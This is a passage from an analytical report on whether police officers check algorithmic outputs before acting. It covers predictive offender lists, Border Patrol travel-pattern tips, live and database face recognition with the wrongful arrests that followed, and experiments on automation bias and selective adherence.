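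People on the list were no less likely than the comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested later for a shooting. Commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names, and the researchers suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects for shootings they were trying to solve.

Another possible explanation is that the model picked up on something the researchers' comparison missed, and the people on the list really did commit more shootings. But if the researchers are right, officers put the list to a different use rather than deferring to it or overriding it. The list covered likely victims as well as likely shooters, so a high rank was poor evidence that someone had shot anybody.

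### How a stop could raise the score in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police programme Operation LASER ranked people with a points system simple enough to work out by hand. The sociologist Sarah Brayne studied the programme during five years of fieldwork with the force, interviewing officers and civilian staff, shadowing analysts and riding along on patrols. According to *How Bias Sneaks into Big-Data Policing*, a University of Texas at Austin article about her book *Predict and Surveil*, a person got five points for known gang affiliation, five for earlier arrests with a handgun, and one for every "police contact", meaning each time an officer stopped them and filled in a card.

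Each day the force's databases listed the twelve "worst" chronic offenders in each division. Officers were then more likely to approach these people, and being approached added points to their scores, which made them more likely to appear on the next list.

Suppose the twelfth person in a division has 16 points and the thirteenth has 15. Officers look out for only the twelfth and stop him once a week. Each stop adds a point even if it turns up nothing, so five fruitless stops add as many points as a history of handgun arrests. After ten weeks the twelfth person has 26 points and the thirteenth still has 15.

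Counting contacts makes some sense, since a person whom officers keep meeting near crime scenes may be worth watching. But once officers start looking for someone because of his score, the number of contacts partly measures how much attention they pay him.

This kind of error is hard for a supervising officer to catch. If he pulls the cards, he will find that every stop took place and the points add up. To see the problem, he would have to know which stops happened only because the man was on the list, and subtract their points. Brayne used her fieldwork to explain how the loop works, but there is no public count of how many people it kept on the lists.

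The loop also makes the programme hard to evaluate. Police may see the rearrest of a chronic offender as proof that the list works. Brayne asks whether the list is more efficient if officers had to stop him dozens of times before catching him doing anything illegal. In 2019 the police department's inspector general reviewed LASER and PredPol and found no strong evidence that either had reduced crime. The inspector general also raised concerns about inconsistent enforcement and called for more transparency and oversight. The department has since ended LASER.

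### An English force where officers could open the files

Some officers do check the scores. Marciniak (2022), in a study that is also called *Algorithmic policing*, interviewed seven members of a medium-sized English force about software that scores every suspect and convicted offender in its database. The force has used it since 2016. It multiplies two numbers:

score = risk of reoffending × total harm of past offences

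A decision tree estimates the risk of reoffending from how many offences a person has committed in the last two years, how far apart they were and how recent the last one was. The software calculates the harm total by adding up a fixed value for each offence in the person's whole criminal career, such as 100 for a murder or 40 for a burglary. Officers can see both numbers and open the case files used to calculate them.

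A chief inspector described a woman who had appeared on the "most wanted" list. Police had arrested her and more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry and never charged her, but the arrest had raised her score. Officers didn't recognise her name, so they checked her records and took her off the list. If she had already had two burglaries on file, the murder arrest would have raised her harm total from 80 to 180, more than doubling her score even if her risk of reoffending hadn't changed.

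The software is designed to count only offences that led to a conviction or are still before the courts. This should prevent the Los Angeles problem, because a stop that finds nothing adds no points. But the software evidently counted the woman's arrest anyway. An offender manager, who keeps track of known offenders, said that a single tick box determined whether someone was recorded as a suspect or a witness.

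The score also led officers to correct their own mistake. A neighbour had reported a threat between two brothers, and the officers who attended had not thought it especially serious. The software gave the case a very high score. The chief inspector read the history of one of the brothers, a young man, and concluded that the man might well stab his brother, so the force put much stricter safeguards in place. Nobody can know whether he would have done it, but the score drew attention to information the force already had but its officers had overlooked.

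This is the best example so far of officers supervising a score about a person. They had time to look at the case files and the authority to take someone off the list. They also knew about dangers that the software missed. In one case a woman was threatened and then stabbed, but the score gave little warning because there were no earlier offences to count.

However, the officers mostly opened the files of people they didn't know. When they recognized a name, the score confirmed what they already thought, so an inflated score for a well-known local offender could easily go unchecked. Disagreeing with a score was also risky. The chief inspector feared that after a future tragedy someone would point to the score and ask, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?" The scores were a reference point in meetings about priorities, and officers had to justify ignoring them.

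A weaker version of the feedback loop may exist here too. The force prioritises arresting high-scoring people, even for minor offences. A manager described a man wanted for shoplifting who was a priority because he was "a really nasty individual". If high-scoring people are convicted more often as a result than unflagged people who commit the same offences, their scores rise further.

A manager introduced Marciniak to his interviewees, who were "power users" and probably liked the software more than most of their colleagues did. He spoke to them in 2018 and did not watch them make decisions. The interviews show that officers can check these scores, but we don't know how often the rest of the force does.

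### Drivers with a suspicious route

All these systems start with people the police already have on file. Number-plate cameras, however, record everyone who drives past, so a person with no criminal record can become a suspect by taking an unusual trip.

Tau and Burke report that agents in the US Border Patrol's programme have treated drivers as suspicious for making short trips to the border region, taking back roads or using a rental car. Their November 2025 investigation drew on interviews with eight former officials and thousands of pages of documents. Agents and local police call the resulting traffic stops "whisper", "intel" or "wall" stops, because the stated reason hides the real one.

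In September 2026, 404 Media revealed that the units behind some of these tips are called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. It found one in Spokane, Washington, and another in Laredo, Texas. The Spokane team had looked at the financial activity of Kyle Olson, a cannabis farm worker who was driving across Montana, and passed a tip to the state's highway patrol.

In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over*, published in October, Jay Stanley (2026) of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tells the story of Grace Knowles, a young woman from Virginia who was stopped on a road trip through the South. The officer reportedly said that he was with the FBI and that her number plate showed suspicious travel patterns. Stanley thinks the stop may be linked to the Border Patrol programme, but nobody has established a link, and the account rests on her memory of the conversation.

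| Driver | What made police interested | Reason given for the stop | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alek Schott, Texas, March 2022 | An overnight trip towards the border and back | Drifting over a lane line | Deputies searched his truck and found nothing |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, Texas, February 2025 | A request from Border Patrol, which said that his truck could contain contraband | Driving at 50 in a 45 mph zone | Police found no contraband but arrested him over the cash he was carrying; prosecutors brought no charges |
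| Grace Knowles, on the way from New Orleans to Florida, September 2025 | "Suspicious travel patterns" | Staying in the left lane too long | The officer relaxed after she proved where she had been |
| Kyle Olson, Montana, May 2026 | Financial activity and criminal history | An obstructed number plate | Police found cannabis and charged him with drink- or drug-driving and later with intent to distribute |

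These four cases can't show how often the flags are wrong, because they came to light through lawsuits, court files and an officer's disclosures. It is also unclear how much of Olson's flag came from software. The document his defence received describes a Border Patrol agent, Matthew Phelps, reviewing databases and noticing financial patterns "commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". That could describe an algorithm's output or an analyst's own reading of bank data. Gizmodo reports that Phelps also looked at Olson's earlier arrests, so the financial data may not have been decisive.

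### What can the officer at the roadside check?

The officer who makes the stop usually knows very little about the flag. In Montana, Sergeant James Beck wrote that Phelps had told him about a vehicle with "indicators of possible narcotics trafficking", according to The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data*. An officer can't judge that conclusion without knowing what the indicators were. Joel Babb, the deputy who stopped Schott, testified that federal agents watch travel patterns through plate scans and other technology, but he said only that "they have a lot of toys over there" when describing the technology itself.

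Officers can know just as little about the basis for a flag when it comes from their own agency. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an American immigration officer's testimony about a raid in Oregon. The raid followed a lead from ELITE, software that maps where possible deportation targets live and scores how likely each address is to be right. The officer said he didn't know what data the leads came from.

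The officer who stopped Knowles had much more information. He invited her into his car to see a map of everywhere the cameras had recorded hers. The map showed no sightings in New Orleans, so when she said she had come from there, he thought she was lying. The cameras had missed her, and he treated the gap in their coverage as evidence against her. He asked for proof, and she changed his mind with a leaflet from a whiskey museum. Asking for and accepting evidence from outside the system is real supervision, but it came after the stop and depended on her having kept the leaflet.

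Most drivers can't clear themselves so easily. Schott, who sells oilfield supplies, had driven to Carrizo Springs and back for a business meeting and stayed overnight about 80 miles from the border. As with many of IJOP's flags in Xinjiang, the facts were correct but officials misinterpreted them. A deputy at the roadside can't confirm the meeting without a lot of phone calls, so he looks for drugs instead.

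Police need either the driver's permission or probable cause to believe that a car contains evidence of a crime before they can search it. The ACLU of Maine argues that this protects drivers less than it seems to, because intimidated people often agree to a search and officers can use unreliable dog sniffs to create probable cause. Gutierrez Lugo agreed to a search. The officer found no contraband to support the tip, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who were used to paying in cash, and estimated spending $20,000 on legal fees to clear the driver and recover the trailer.

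Local officers seem free to turn down a tip, since Border Patrol requests these stops and no one has reported it ordering them. But they have some reason to cooperate. A federal grant programme, Operation Stonegarden, pays for local officers' overtime on Border Patrol priorities and for number-plate readers. It distributed $342 million over four years, and Congress has set aside $450 million for the next four. An officer who declines a tip may leave no record, which makes it impossible to calculate an acceptance rate.

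### How often are the flags right?

The people who have worked with these flags disagree about how good they are. One former agent in California told Tau and Burke that 85% of his stops led to contraband once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another part of the border didn't know of any successful stop based on travel patterns alone. After the search of Schott's truck turned up nothing, Babb said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this to mean that most of the department's searches find nothing.

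The 85% would be remarkable for an algorithm working alone, because so few drivers are smugglers. If 100 out of a million drivers were carrying contraband, a system that flagged 90 of them and only 1% of everyone else would flag about 10,000 innocent people. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. To be right 85% of the time, the system could flag only about 16 innocent drivers, or one in 62,000.

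A skilled agent could close much of that gap by discarding weak flags before anyone stopped a car. If the 85% figure is accurate, it may be evidence that the agent who looked at the data supervised the system well. But the figure is one man's recollection of his own success, and nobody has published data to check it against.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, defends the programme. It told Tau and Burke that it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that their use is governed by "a stringent, multi-layered policy framework", federal law and the constitution. It made a similar statement about the Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams, and said that revealing its methods or data sources could compromise investigations and endanger agents and the public. It would not tell 404 Media what financial activity it monitors or whether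 it had a warrant in Olson's case. EPIC's *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* criticises it for refusing to explain how it got the records.

Part of this defence is reasonable. A smuggler who knew which routes triggered a flag would take a different route. Officers also made stops like these long before they had algorithms. A former Border Patrol official compared the system to the hunches agents used to develop in the field before finding a legal reason, such as speeding, to pull the driver over. In Olson's case, the tip about drugs led police to cannabis, though he says he was taking it home from a licensed farm.

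But CBP could publish how many stops it requested last year, and how many of them turned up contraband, without revealing its methods or telling smugglers which roads to avoid. Without those numbers, outsiders have to trust that the policy framework works.

### One agency flags and another acts

The federal agent can see the travel data but not the driver, and the local officer who can talk to the driver usually can't see the data. Each has some of the information needed to catch a mistake, but as with the Swiss burglary alerts, each can easily assume that somebody else has checked.

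The paperwork makes it harder to work out afterwards who decided what. Babb testified that he usually writes "subsequent to prior knowledge" in his reports, which shows he had a tip but gives few details about it. He was in a WhatsApp group with federal agents and deleted the chat from his phone, though Schott's lawyers recovered some messages. Former officials told Tau and Burke that Border Patrol had tried to keep its plate readers out of police reports and court documents, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing details about them. Accounts differ on who flagged Schott. Tau and Burke say it was Border Patrol, whereas Stanley says it was a federal fusion centre, an office where agencies pool intelligence.

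Schott sued two deputies, the sheriff and Bexar County, but no federal agency, in the *Original Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Retrospective Relief* (2023) filed by his lawyers at the Institute for Justice. In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable, as the Institute announced in *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff's Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026). Putman's *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that Schott had not committed the traffic offence and that the stop came from a county policy or custom.

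So the jury found the agency that stopped Schott responsible. The agency that flagged him was not on trial. The verdict also reveals little about the flag itself. Under a 1996 Supreme Court decision, American police can stop a driver for a real traffic offence whatever their motive. If Schott's tyres had touched the line, the stop would probably have been lawful, even though the suspicion behind it would have been just as mistaken. Babb said in his deposition that the Texas traffic code contains "thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for".

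The verdict gives Texas sheriffs a reason to make sure the traffic offence is real. It gives them much less reason to ask whether the tip is any good, and it puts no direct pressure on the federal agents who send the tips. A letter from Senator Markey's office (2025) treats the local officers as acting on CBP's behalf, which would place more of the responsibility with CBP. But the letter is a request for information and doesn't settle who is legally liable.

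Wrongly flagged drivers are also the least likely to find out that they were flagged. Olson learned about the tip because prosecutors charged him and had to hand over documents to his defence. A driver whom police search and release gets no such documents, so he may go home believing that police stopped him for drifting over a line. The agent who flagged him may never learn that the search found nothing.

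## Do officers check a face-recognition match before acting?

A face-recognition screen shows the officer both pictures the software compared, while a deputy who stops a car on a federal tip can rarely see the travel data behind it. A face-recognition match can still be hard to check, because the software only flags people who look alike, and people aren't very good at telling similar-looking strangers apart.

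Police use face recognition in two ways. In live use, as in London, an officer has seconds to compare a passer-by with a watchlist photograph. In a database search, a detective searches old photographs for a match to a picture of an unknown suspect, and has days or months to check the result.

| | Live alert | Database search |
|---|---|---|
| Police start with | A watchlist of people they want to find | A picture of someone they can't name |
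| The software returns | An alert when a passing face scores above a threshold | A list of people who resemble the suspect |
| First human check | An operator compares the two images | An examiner or detective decides whether anyone on the list is the suspect |
| Second human check | An officer stops the person and asks for proof of identity | A detective looks for other evidence linking the person to the crime |

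The second check is much easier when face recognition is used live, because an officer can usually tell from a passport whether the person in the street is the one on the watchlist. After a database search, the suspect's passport only confirms his name, and the detective still has to find out whether he is the man in the picture.

### Seconds to decide

In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) followed what happened after each live alert at six trial deployments. Fussey watched the operators in their control room, usually a van, where they had to judge whether a match was more likely right than wrong. If they accepted it, they radioed a description to nearby officers, who stopped the person and checked an identity document or fingerprints.

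The software produced 46 alerts. The table leaves out three that came before officers were in position and one repeat.

| Deployment | Alerts | Judged credible | People stopped | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
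| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 26 | 22 | 8 |

Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts (62%), lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Fourteen of the 22 were the wrong person. Officers didn't stop the people flagged in the 16 alerts they rejected, so nobody knows whether those alerts were wrong. Even if all 16 were wrong, the checks before the stop caught at most 16 of 30 wrong alerts, just over half.

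The operators accepted the first seven alerts, six of which were wrong, and did not reject one until the third day. From then on they rejected almost half. They had heard at briefings that an alert was never enough on its own, but an officer at one briefing also called the system "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist.

Officers often acted before anyone had finished comparing the faces. On the second day in Soho, one operator was still studying an alert and had begun to conclude that the age difference was too great, but a colleague had already left the van and stopped the man, who turned out to be the day's only confirmed match. The day before, the radio and tablets had failed, so an officer ran the length of Leicester Square after the wrong person. A calmer look at the images showed that only the face on the watchlist had moles and that the eyes were a different colour.

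Operators also radioed descriptions while they were still deciding, to give themselves more time. Officers tried to stop the person each time, even when the operators later rejected the match. When operators in London disagreed, the rule was to go ahead with the stop. Fussey and Murray call this pattern a "presumption to intervene".

At the last deployment, in Romford, officers on the street had handheld devices that were supposed to add a second check. The devices received each alert at the same time as the van and also showed matches too weak to meet the van's threshold. Street officers never rejected a match that the team in the van had accepted, but they often stopped people the team had decided to leave alone, so the second check only added stops. Street officers made the decisive choice on at least five occasions and were right twice. One of those two stops caught a wanted person whom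 the team in the van had wrongly dismissed. One of the three mistaken stops was of a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street before an identity check showed he was the wrong person.

In Stratford, the officers stood so close to the cameras that a matched person reached them within seconds. If they had stood further away, the operators could have looked at each match for longer, but the officers would have lost more people in the crowd.

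Officers also can't tell by comparing faces that a watchlist is out of date. One of the eight correct matches in London was of a man whose case the courts had already dealt with.

### Thousands of alerts in Cardiff

Police in South Wales were much more willing to reject alerts. *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, by Fussey, Davies and Innes, combines the London observations with a study of 12 South Wales operations in 2017 and 2018. Around the Champions League football final in Cardiff, the software produced 2,632 alerts, and operators judged only 78 (3%) credible. Many of the watchlist photographs, which came from several countries, were of poor quality. At the other 11 operations, officers accepted 80 of 268 alerts (30%). The share ranged from none of five at a Stereophonics concert to all six at a Liam Gallagher concert.

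So officers can reject matches in large numbers when most are obviously bad, but this doesn't tell us whether they rejected the right ones. The researchers could follow alerts through to the identity check only in London, where the police used one site at a time. At the football final, the researchers saw operators grow bored and frustrated with the false alerts, and a bored operator could easily have dismissed a real match among the thousands.

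Trainers in South Wales told operators to ignore the software's similarity score and look at the faces. Operators still read high scores aloud, and in London a high score sometimes tipped the decision towards a stop. This apparent deference may have been sensible. In Fussey and Murray's list of scores for the 17 stops in Soho and Romford, all six matches that scored 0.61 or more were correct, compared with two of the 11 that scored lower. The numbers are small, and it is easy to pick a good cut-off in hindsight, but the score seems to have contained information that officers couldn't get by eye.

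The threshold for an alert was 0.55 during the London trials, and the Metropolitan Police (the Met) now uses 0.64. At 0.64, the Soho and Romford trials would have produced only three of the 37 alerts in the table. All three were correct, but the force would have missed five other correct matches. This is only a rough guide, because the current software may score faces differently. Fussey and colleagues point out that raising the threshold leaves more of the decision to the algorithm, because officers never see the borderline cases.

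### London's figures now

False alerts have become rare. Live face recognition led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that the system wrongly flagged ten people in that period, eight of them black. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false, compared with 64% of the stops in the trials. After winning its High Court case in 2026, the force said in *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* that more than three million faces had passed its cameras the year before, with 12 false alerts, and that it had made more than 2,100 arrests in total.

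The system wrongly flagged ten people, and officers did not stop four of them. They spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none of them, according to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. The checks before the stop therefore caught at most four of the ten errors, and perhaps fewer, because some of those four people may have walked away. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, but nothing in them suggests that operators have become better at spotting a wrong match. The higher threshold probably explains much more of the improvement than better checking does.

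It is unclear whether the Met publishes the number of alerts that its operators reject. Its headline figures are arrests and false alerts, which don't show how often operators dismiss correct matches, or whether they dismiss any alerts in a typical week. The figures also leave out people who were correctly identified but not arrested. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* says that most of the people flagged weren't wanted for arrest. Some of them may have been on the watchlist for another reason, since the trial watchlists could include people at risk.

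The Met is moving from vans to fixed cameras. In a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London, staff monitored cameras on lampposts remotely while officers waited nearby. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The force plans to install similar cameras in the West End by the end of 2026. A remote operator can't run out of a van after somebody, which removes one of the shortcuts seen in Soho, but officers on the street can still act before checking a match.

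### Days to decide

Unlike the London operators, a detective who searches a database has time to check a match, and American police policies call for this. Nathan Freed Wessler, a lawyer at the ACLU, quotes the main association of police chiefs as calling a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more". Detroit's 2019 policy called it an investigative lead that could not count as a positive identification. Many other departments give similar warnings. A detective who follows such a "lead only" policy has to find separate evidence, such as phone records, fingerprints or a failed alibi, before arresting anyone.

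The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) tested these promises against police records. The newspaper identified 75 departments that used face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. Seventeen of the 40 gave too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One police report called an unconfirmed result a "100% match".

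The investigation shows that written policies failed to prevent such arrests in many different places. It does not show how often officers skipped the check, because the count of 15 departments out of 23 includes any department where this happened, whether once or routinely. The 23 are also not a random sample, because they had kept good records and were willing to release them. Departments that keep no records may well be worse.

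Some departments disputed this or said that officers can tell for themselves whether two photographs show the same person. In Florence, Kentucky, police arrested people in four cases without other evidence. One of those arrested pleaded guilty, so skipping the check doesn't always lead to the wrong person. The local prosecutor said that officers must be free to use common sense. But an officer who compares the two faces again is repeating what the software did. In the case of Robert Williams, a trained examiner in Michigan made that comparison and wrongly picked him out of hundreds of candidates. She later explained, "I loved his facial hair growth pattern". The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that detectives took no statements from people who were in the shop during the theft. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time.

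Even a correct face match can lead to the wrong arrest. Jason Vernau spent three days in custody in Miami after software matched him to a bank's security footage. He was the man in the footage, but he had been cashing a legitimate cheque, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Checking the time stamp on his transaction would have revealed the mistake, which no comparison of faces could have done.

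Other officials can catch the error only if they know how the police identified the suspect. A detective in Louisiana obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid, who lived in Georgia, based only on a face-recognition match. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that the detective's affidavit attributed the identification to "a credible source" and didn't mention the software. A detective in Baton Rouge then used the same identification to get a second warrant. The judges couldn't question a match they didn't know about, and the second detective seems to have assumed that the identification had already been checked. Reid spent nearly a week in jail.

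### Christopher Gatlin

In December 2020 two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told police that he remembered almost nothing. The detective, Matthew Shute, studied the video and visited homeless shelters without success. Months later he submitted a blurry still of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask to a face-recognition program that searched more than 250,000 police photographs. According to its manual, the program needed a high-quality image, but it returned several names anyway, including Christopher Gatlin's.

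Under the city's policy, such results were "nonscientific" and "should not be used as the sole basis for any decision". Police did look for more evidence, which came from Feldman's memory. In August 2021 they showed him photographs of six men. He put Gatlin's on the discard pile and pointed to someone else. The detectives didn't immediately accept this, and Feldman brought Gatlin's picture back, unsure which of the two it was. Another detective, Matthew Welle, encouraged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap. Feldman then chose Gatlin, and Welle told him to circle the photograph and sign it.

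That was the only evidence police had when they filed the complaint, which said that Gatlin "has been identified" without saying how. He spent 16 months in jail, according to The Washington Post, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. His public defender learned that an officer had recorded the session with Feldman on a body camera. The judge watched the video in February 2024 and ruled the identification inadmissible. When asked in court, Shute said these steps were not a reliable way to identify a suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month.

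Shute had eight months to check the match, a policy requiring him to be careful, and a witness who at first rejected the match. That rejection was the independent information that supervision requires, but the detectives talked the witness out of it.

Gatlin has since sued the police. In August 2026 he added Amazon Web Services as a defendant, claiming that its Rekognition software was a faulty product, according to ID Tech Wire's *Amazon named defendant in St. Louis Rekognition false-arrest suit* (2026). Amazon says its terms prohibit police from using the software for criminal investigations.

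### Why a witness may confirm the wrong match

A line-up based on a face-recognition match can mislead a witness even if the detective does everything right. The software searches a huge collection of photographs for the faces most like the culprit's. If the culprit isn't in the collection, the top match is an innocent lookalike. Police then show the witness the lookalike's photograph alongside five others that they didn't find through such a search. The witness should say that the culprit isn't there, but the lookalike's face seems far more familiar than the rest.

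Suppose a witness would pick the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man for a reason unrelated to his looks, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. A guilty suspect is then six times as likely to be picked as an innocent one, so being picked is useful evidence. If the software found the innocent man because he looks like the culprit, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and a guilty suspect is then only 1.2 times as likely to be picked. If the suspect had a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up, being picked would raise that to 60% in the first case, but only to about 23% in the second.

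These numbers are invented, but police have built several cases on the second kind of line-up. Wessler describes three in Detroit, including those of Williams and Porcha Woodruff, whom six officers arrested for carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Police based each warrant on a false match and a witness who picked the same person. Robert Dillon's arrest in Florida in August 2024 followed the same pattern, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*. He lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where the crime took place.

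These detectives nominally had two pieces of evidence, so they may have believed they were following the policy. Detroit's police chief later acknowledged that going straight from a match to a line-up can taint the line-up. In a 2024 settlement with Williams, the city agreed that officers must collect independent evidence before asking for a warrant.

Gatlin's case is a less clear example because Feldman first chose someone else. The detectives' confidence in the match did more harm than any resemblance.

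### The case for the technology, and the missing rate

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, says that live facial recognition cameras help to catch people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and sexual offences against children. The force also reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5% from a year earlier, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. This comparison can't show that the cameras caused the fall. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that railway police elsewhere in London scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one false match and no arrests directly from the technology.

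Face-recognition searches have helped solve many difficult cases, including the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Federal investigators there added phone locations and social media posts to the matches, as a "lead only" policy requires. Police can also point out that mistaken witnesses were sending innocent people to prison long before the software existed. Mistaken identifications contributed to the convictions in 986 American exonerations between 1989 and the Post's report, more than a quarter of the total. Judging the software fairly would require comparing wrongful arrests after a face match with wrongful arrests after older methods, but nobody seems to have the data.

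The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests in the United States in January 2025, and all eight cases were eventually dismissed. The ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* gives a later, higher count. We can't calculate how often a match leads to a wrongful arrest from either count, because no one knows how many arrests have followed a match. The vendor Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 departments use its product, but few departments keep records of their searches.

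The count of mistakes is also incomplete. Only seven states had laws explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose a face-recognition search, and some officers worded their reports to hide it, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. A defendant who doesn't know about the search can't challenge it, and if he pleads guilty to avoid a trial, his case will probably never be counted as an error. The rise from eight known cases to more than a dozen could mean that police are making more mistakes, or that lawyers are finding more of them because they have learned what to ask for.

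Even a complete list of wrongful arrests would leave out the false matches that detectives caught. If a detective finds that a matched man was in another state and drops the lead, there is no arrest to count. To measure how well detectives check matches, a department would have to log every search and record what happened to each lead.

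## Why do officers accept some flags and reject others?

Detectives in St. Louis stuck with a face-recognition match after the victim had put the suspect's photograph on the discard pile, while patrol officers in Philadelphia dismissed a crime map's squares as obviously wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even against one's own evidence, could explain the detectives' decision. Selective adherence, the tendency to follow a system only when it agrees with what one already believes, could explain both groups' decisions.

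Both theories predict that an officer will accept a flag when the officer and the software agree. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence for one theory over the other, and a good test has to include advice that officers disagree with.

| Officer's own view | Software | If automation bias is at work | If selective adherence is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Officer accepts a correct flag | Officer accepts a correct flag |
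| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Nobody catches the error | Nobody catches the error |
| Right | Wrong | Officer drops a correct view | Officer catches the error |
| Wrong | Right | Software corrects the officer | Officer's mistake stands |

### What Dutch officers did with a computer's advice

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen ran this kind of test in 2021 for *Just like I thought*. They invited about 400 Dutch street officers to take an online survey, and 124 completed at least one of its three scenarios, giving 294 responses. Each scenario described a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing and asked the officer to help seal off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted escape routes and recommended one of two locations.

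Before the survey, the researchers interviewed officers to find out which location most would choose. For the cash-machine robbery, they expected officers to choose the location near the motorway, because such robbers usually flee in fast cars. The survey randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected location or the other one, and whether it gave a short reason. Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7.

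| System's recommendation | Average trust without a reason | Average trust with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| The location officers would expect | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other location | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted advice about 0.38 points less when it contradicted their professional judgement (plausible range 0.13 to 0.62). Giving a reason for the advice raised trust by 0.13 points, but that difference could easily be chance.

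Officers in Selten and colleagues' study rated their trust in advice above the midpoint of the scale even when it was unexplained and contradicted them. The paper's conclusion that officers "only trust" advice that confirms what they already thought is therefore too strong. The paper doesn't report how often officers followed each kind of advice, but it finds that each extra point of trust raised the odds of following by about 28%. If only trust mattered, an officer who followed contradicting advice 50% of the time would follow confirming advice about 52% of the time. The real gap is probably larger, because many officers would have picked the location they expected anyway. Data from the officers who chose without any recommendation would have helped to measure this, but the researchers left that group out of the analysis because it didn't fit their hypotheses.

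Officers can also have good reason to trust advice less when it contradicts their own judgment. Suppose an officer and the software each pick the better of two locations 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. Agreement is weaker evidence if their mistakes are related, for instance because the software learned from the records of officers with the same assumptions. If they always made the same mistakes, their agreement would be right only 70% of the time, but the officer would probably still find it reassuring.

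### Officials and the childcare benefits scandal

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, tested whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert. Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board and chose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10, supposedly 95% accurate at predicting performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

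| Participants | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go, algorithm's score | Same, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

None of the three experiments found automation bias, and the civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the consultants. If the score was 95% accurate, participants may have been too sceptical. But they had a contradictory evaluation next to the score, and nobody would hold them responsible for the decision. An officer who receives only a risk score has much less information to weigh against it.

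In the second experiment, some of the lowest-scoring teachers also had a Moroccan surname. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% let a teacher with a Moroccan surname go, compared with 8.6% when she had a typical Dutch name. This fits selective adherence based on stereotypes, but the evidence is weak because the difference is significant only on a one-sided test and came mostly from people who thought consultants had produced the score. The civil servants were less likely to let the teacher go when she had a Moroccan name (5.0% against 8.3%).

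The civil servants took the survey weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that flagged claims partly by nationality, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants brought up the scandal themselves. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think it had made them more alert to discrimination. The civil servants may also have given the answer that looked best, since the survey came through a panel linked to the government.

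The scandal is probably better evidence than the experiment. Tax officials checked the flagged claims by hand and could ask families for more information. The Dutch data protection authority found that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' investigations were discriminatory. In the first table's terms, the officials and the software were often wrong in the same way, so the manual checks did little to protect the families.

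### American professionals and retired police

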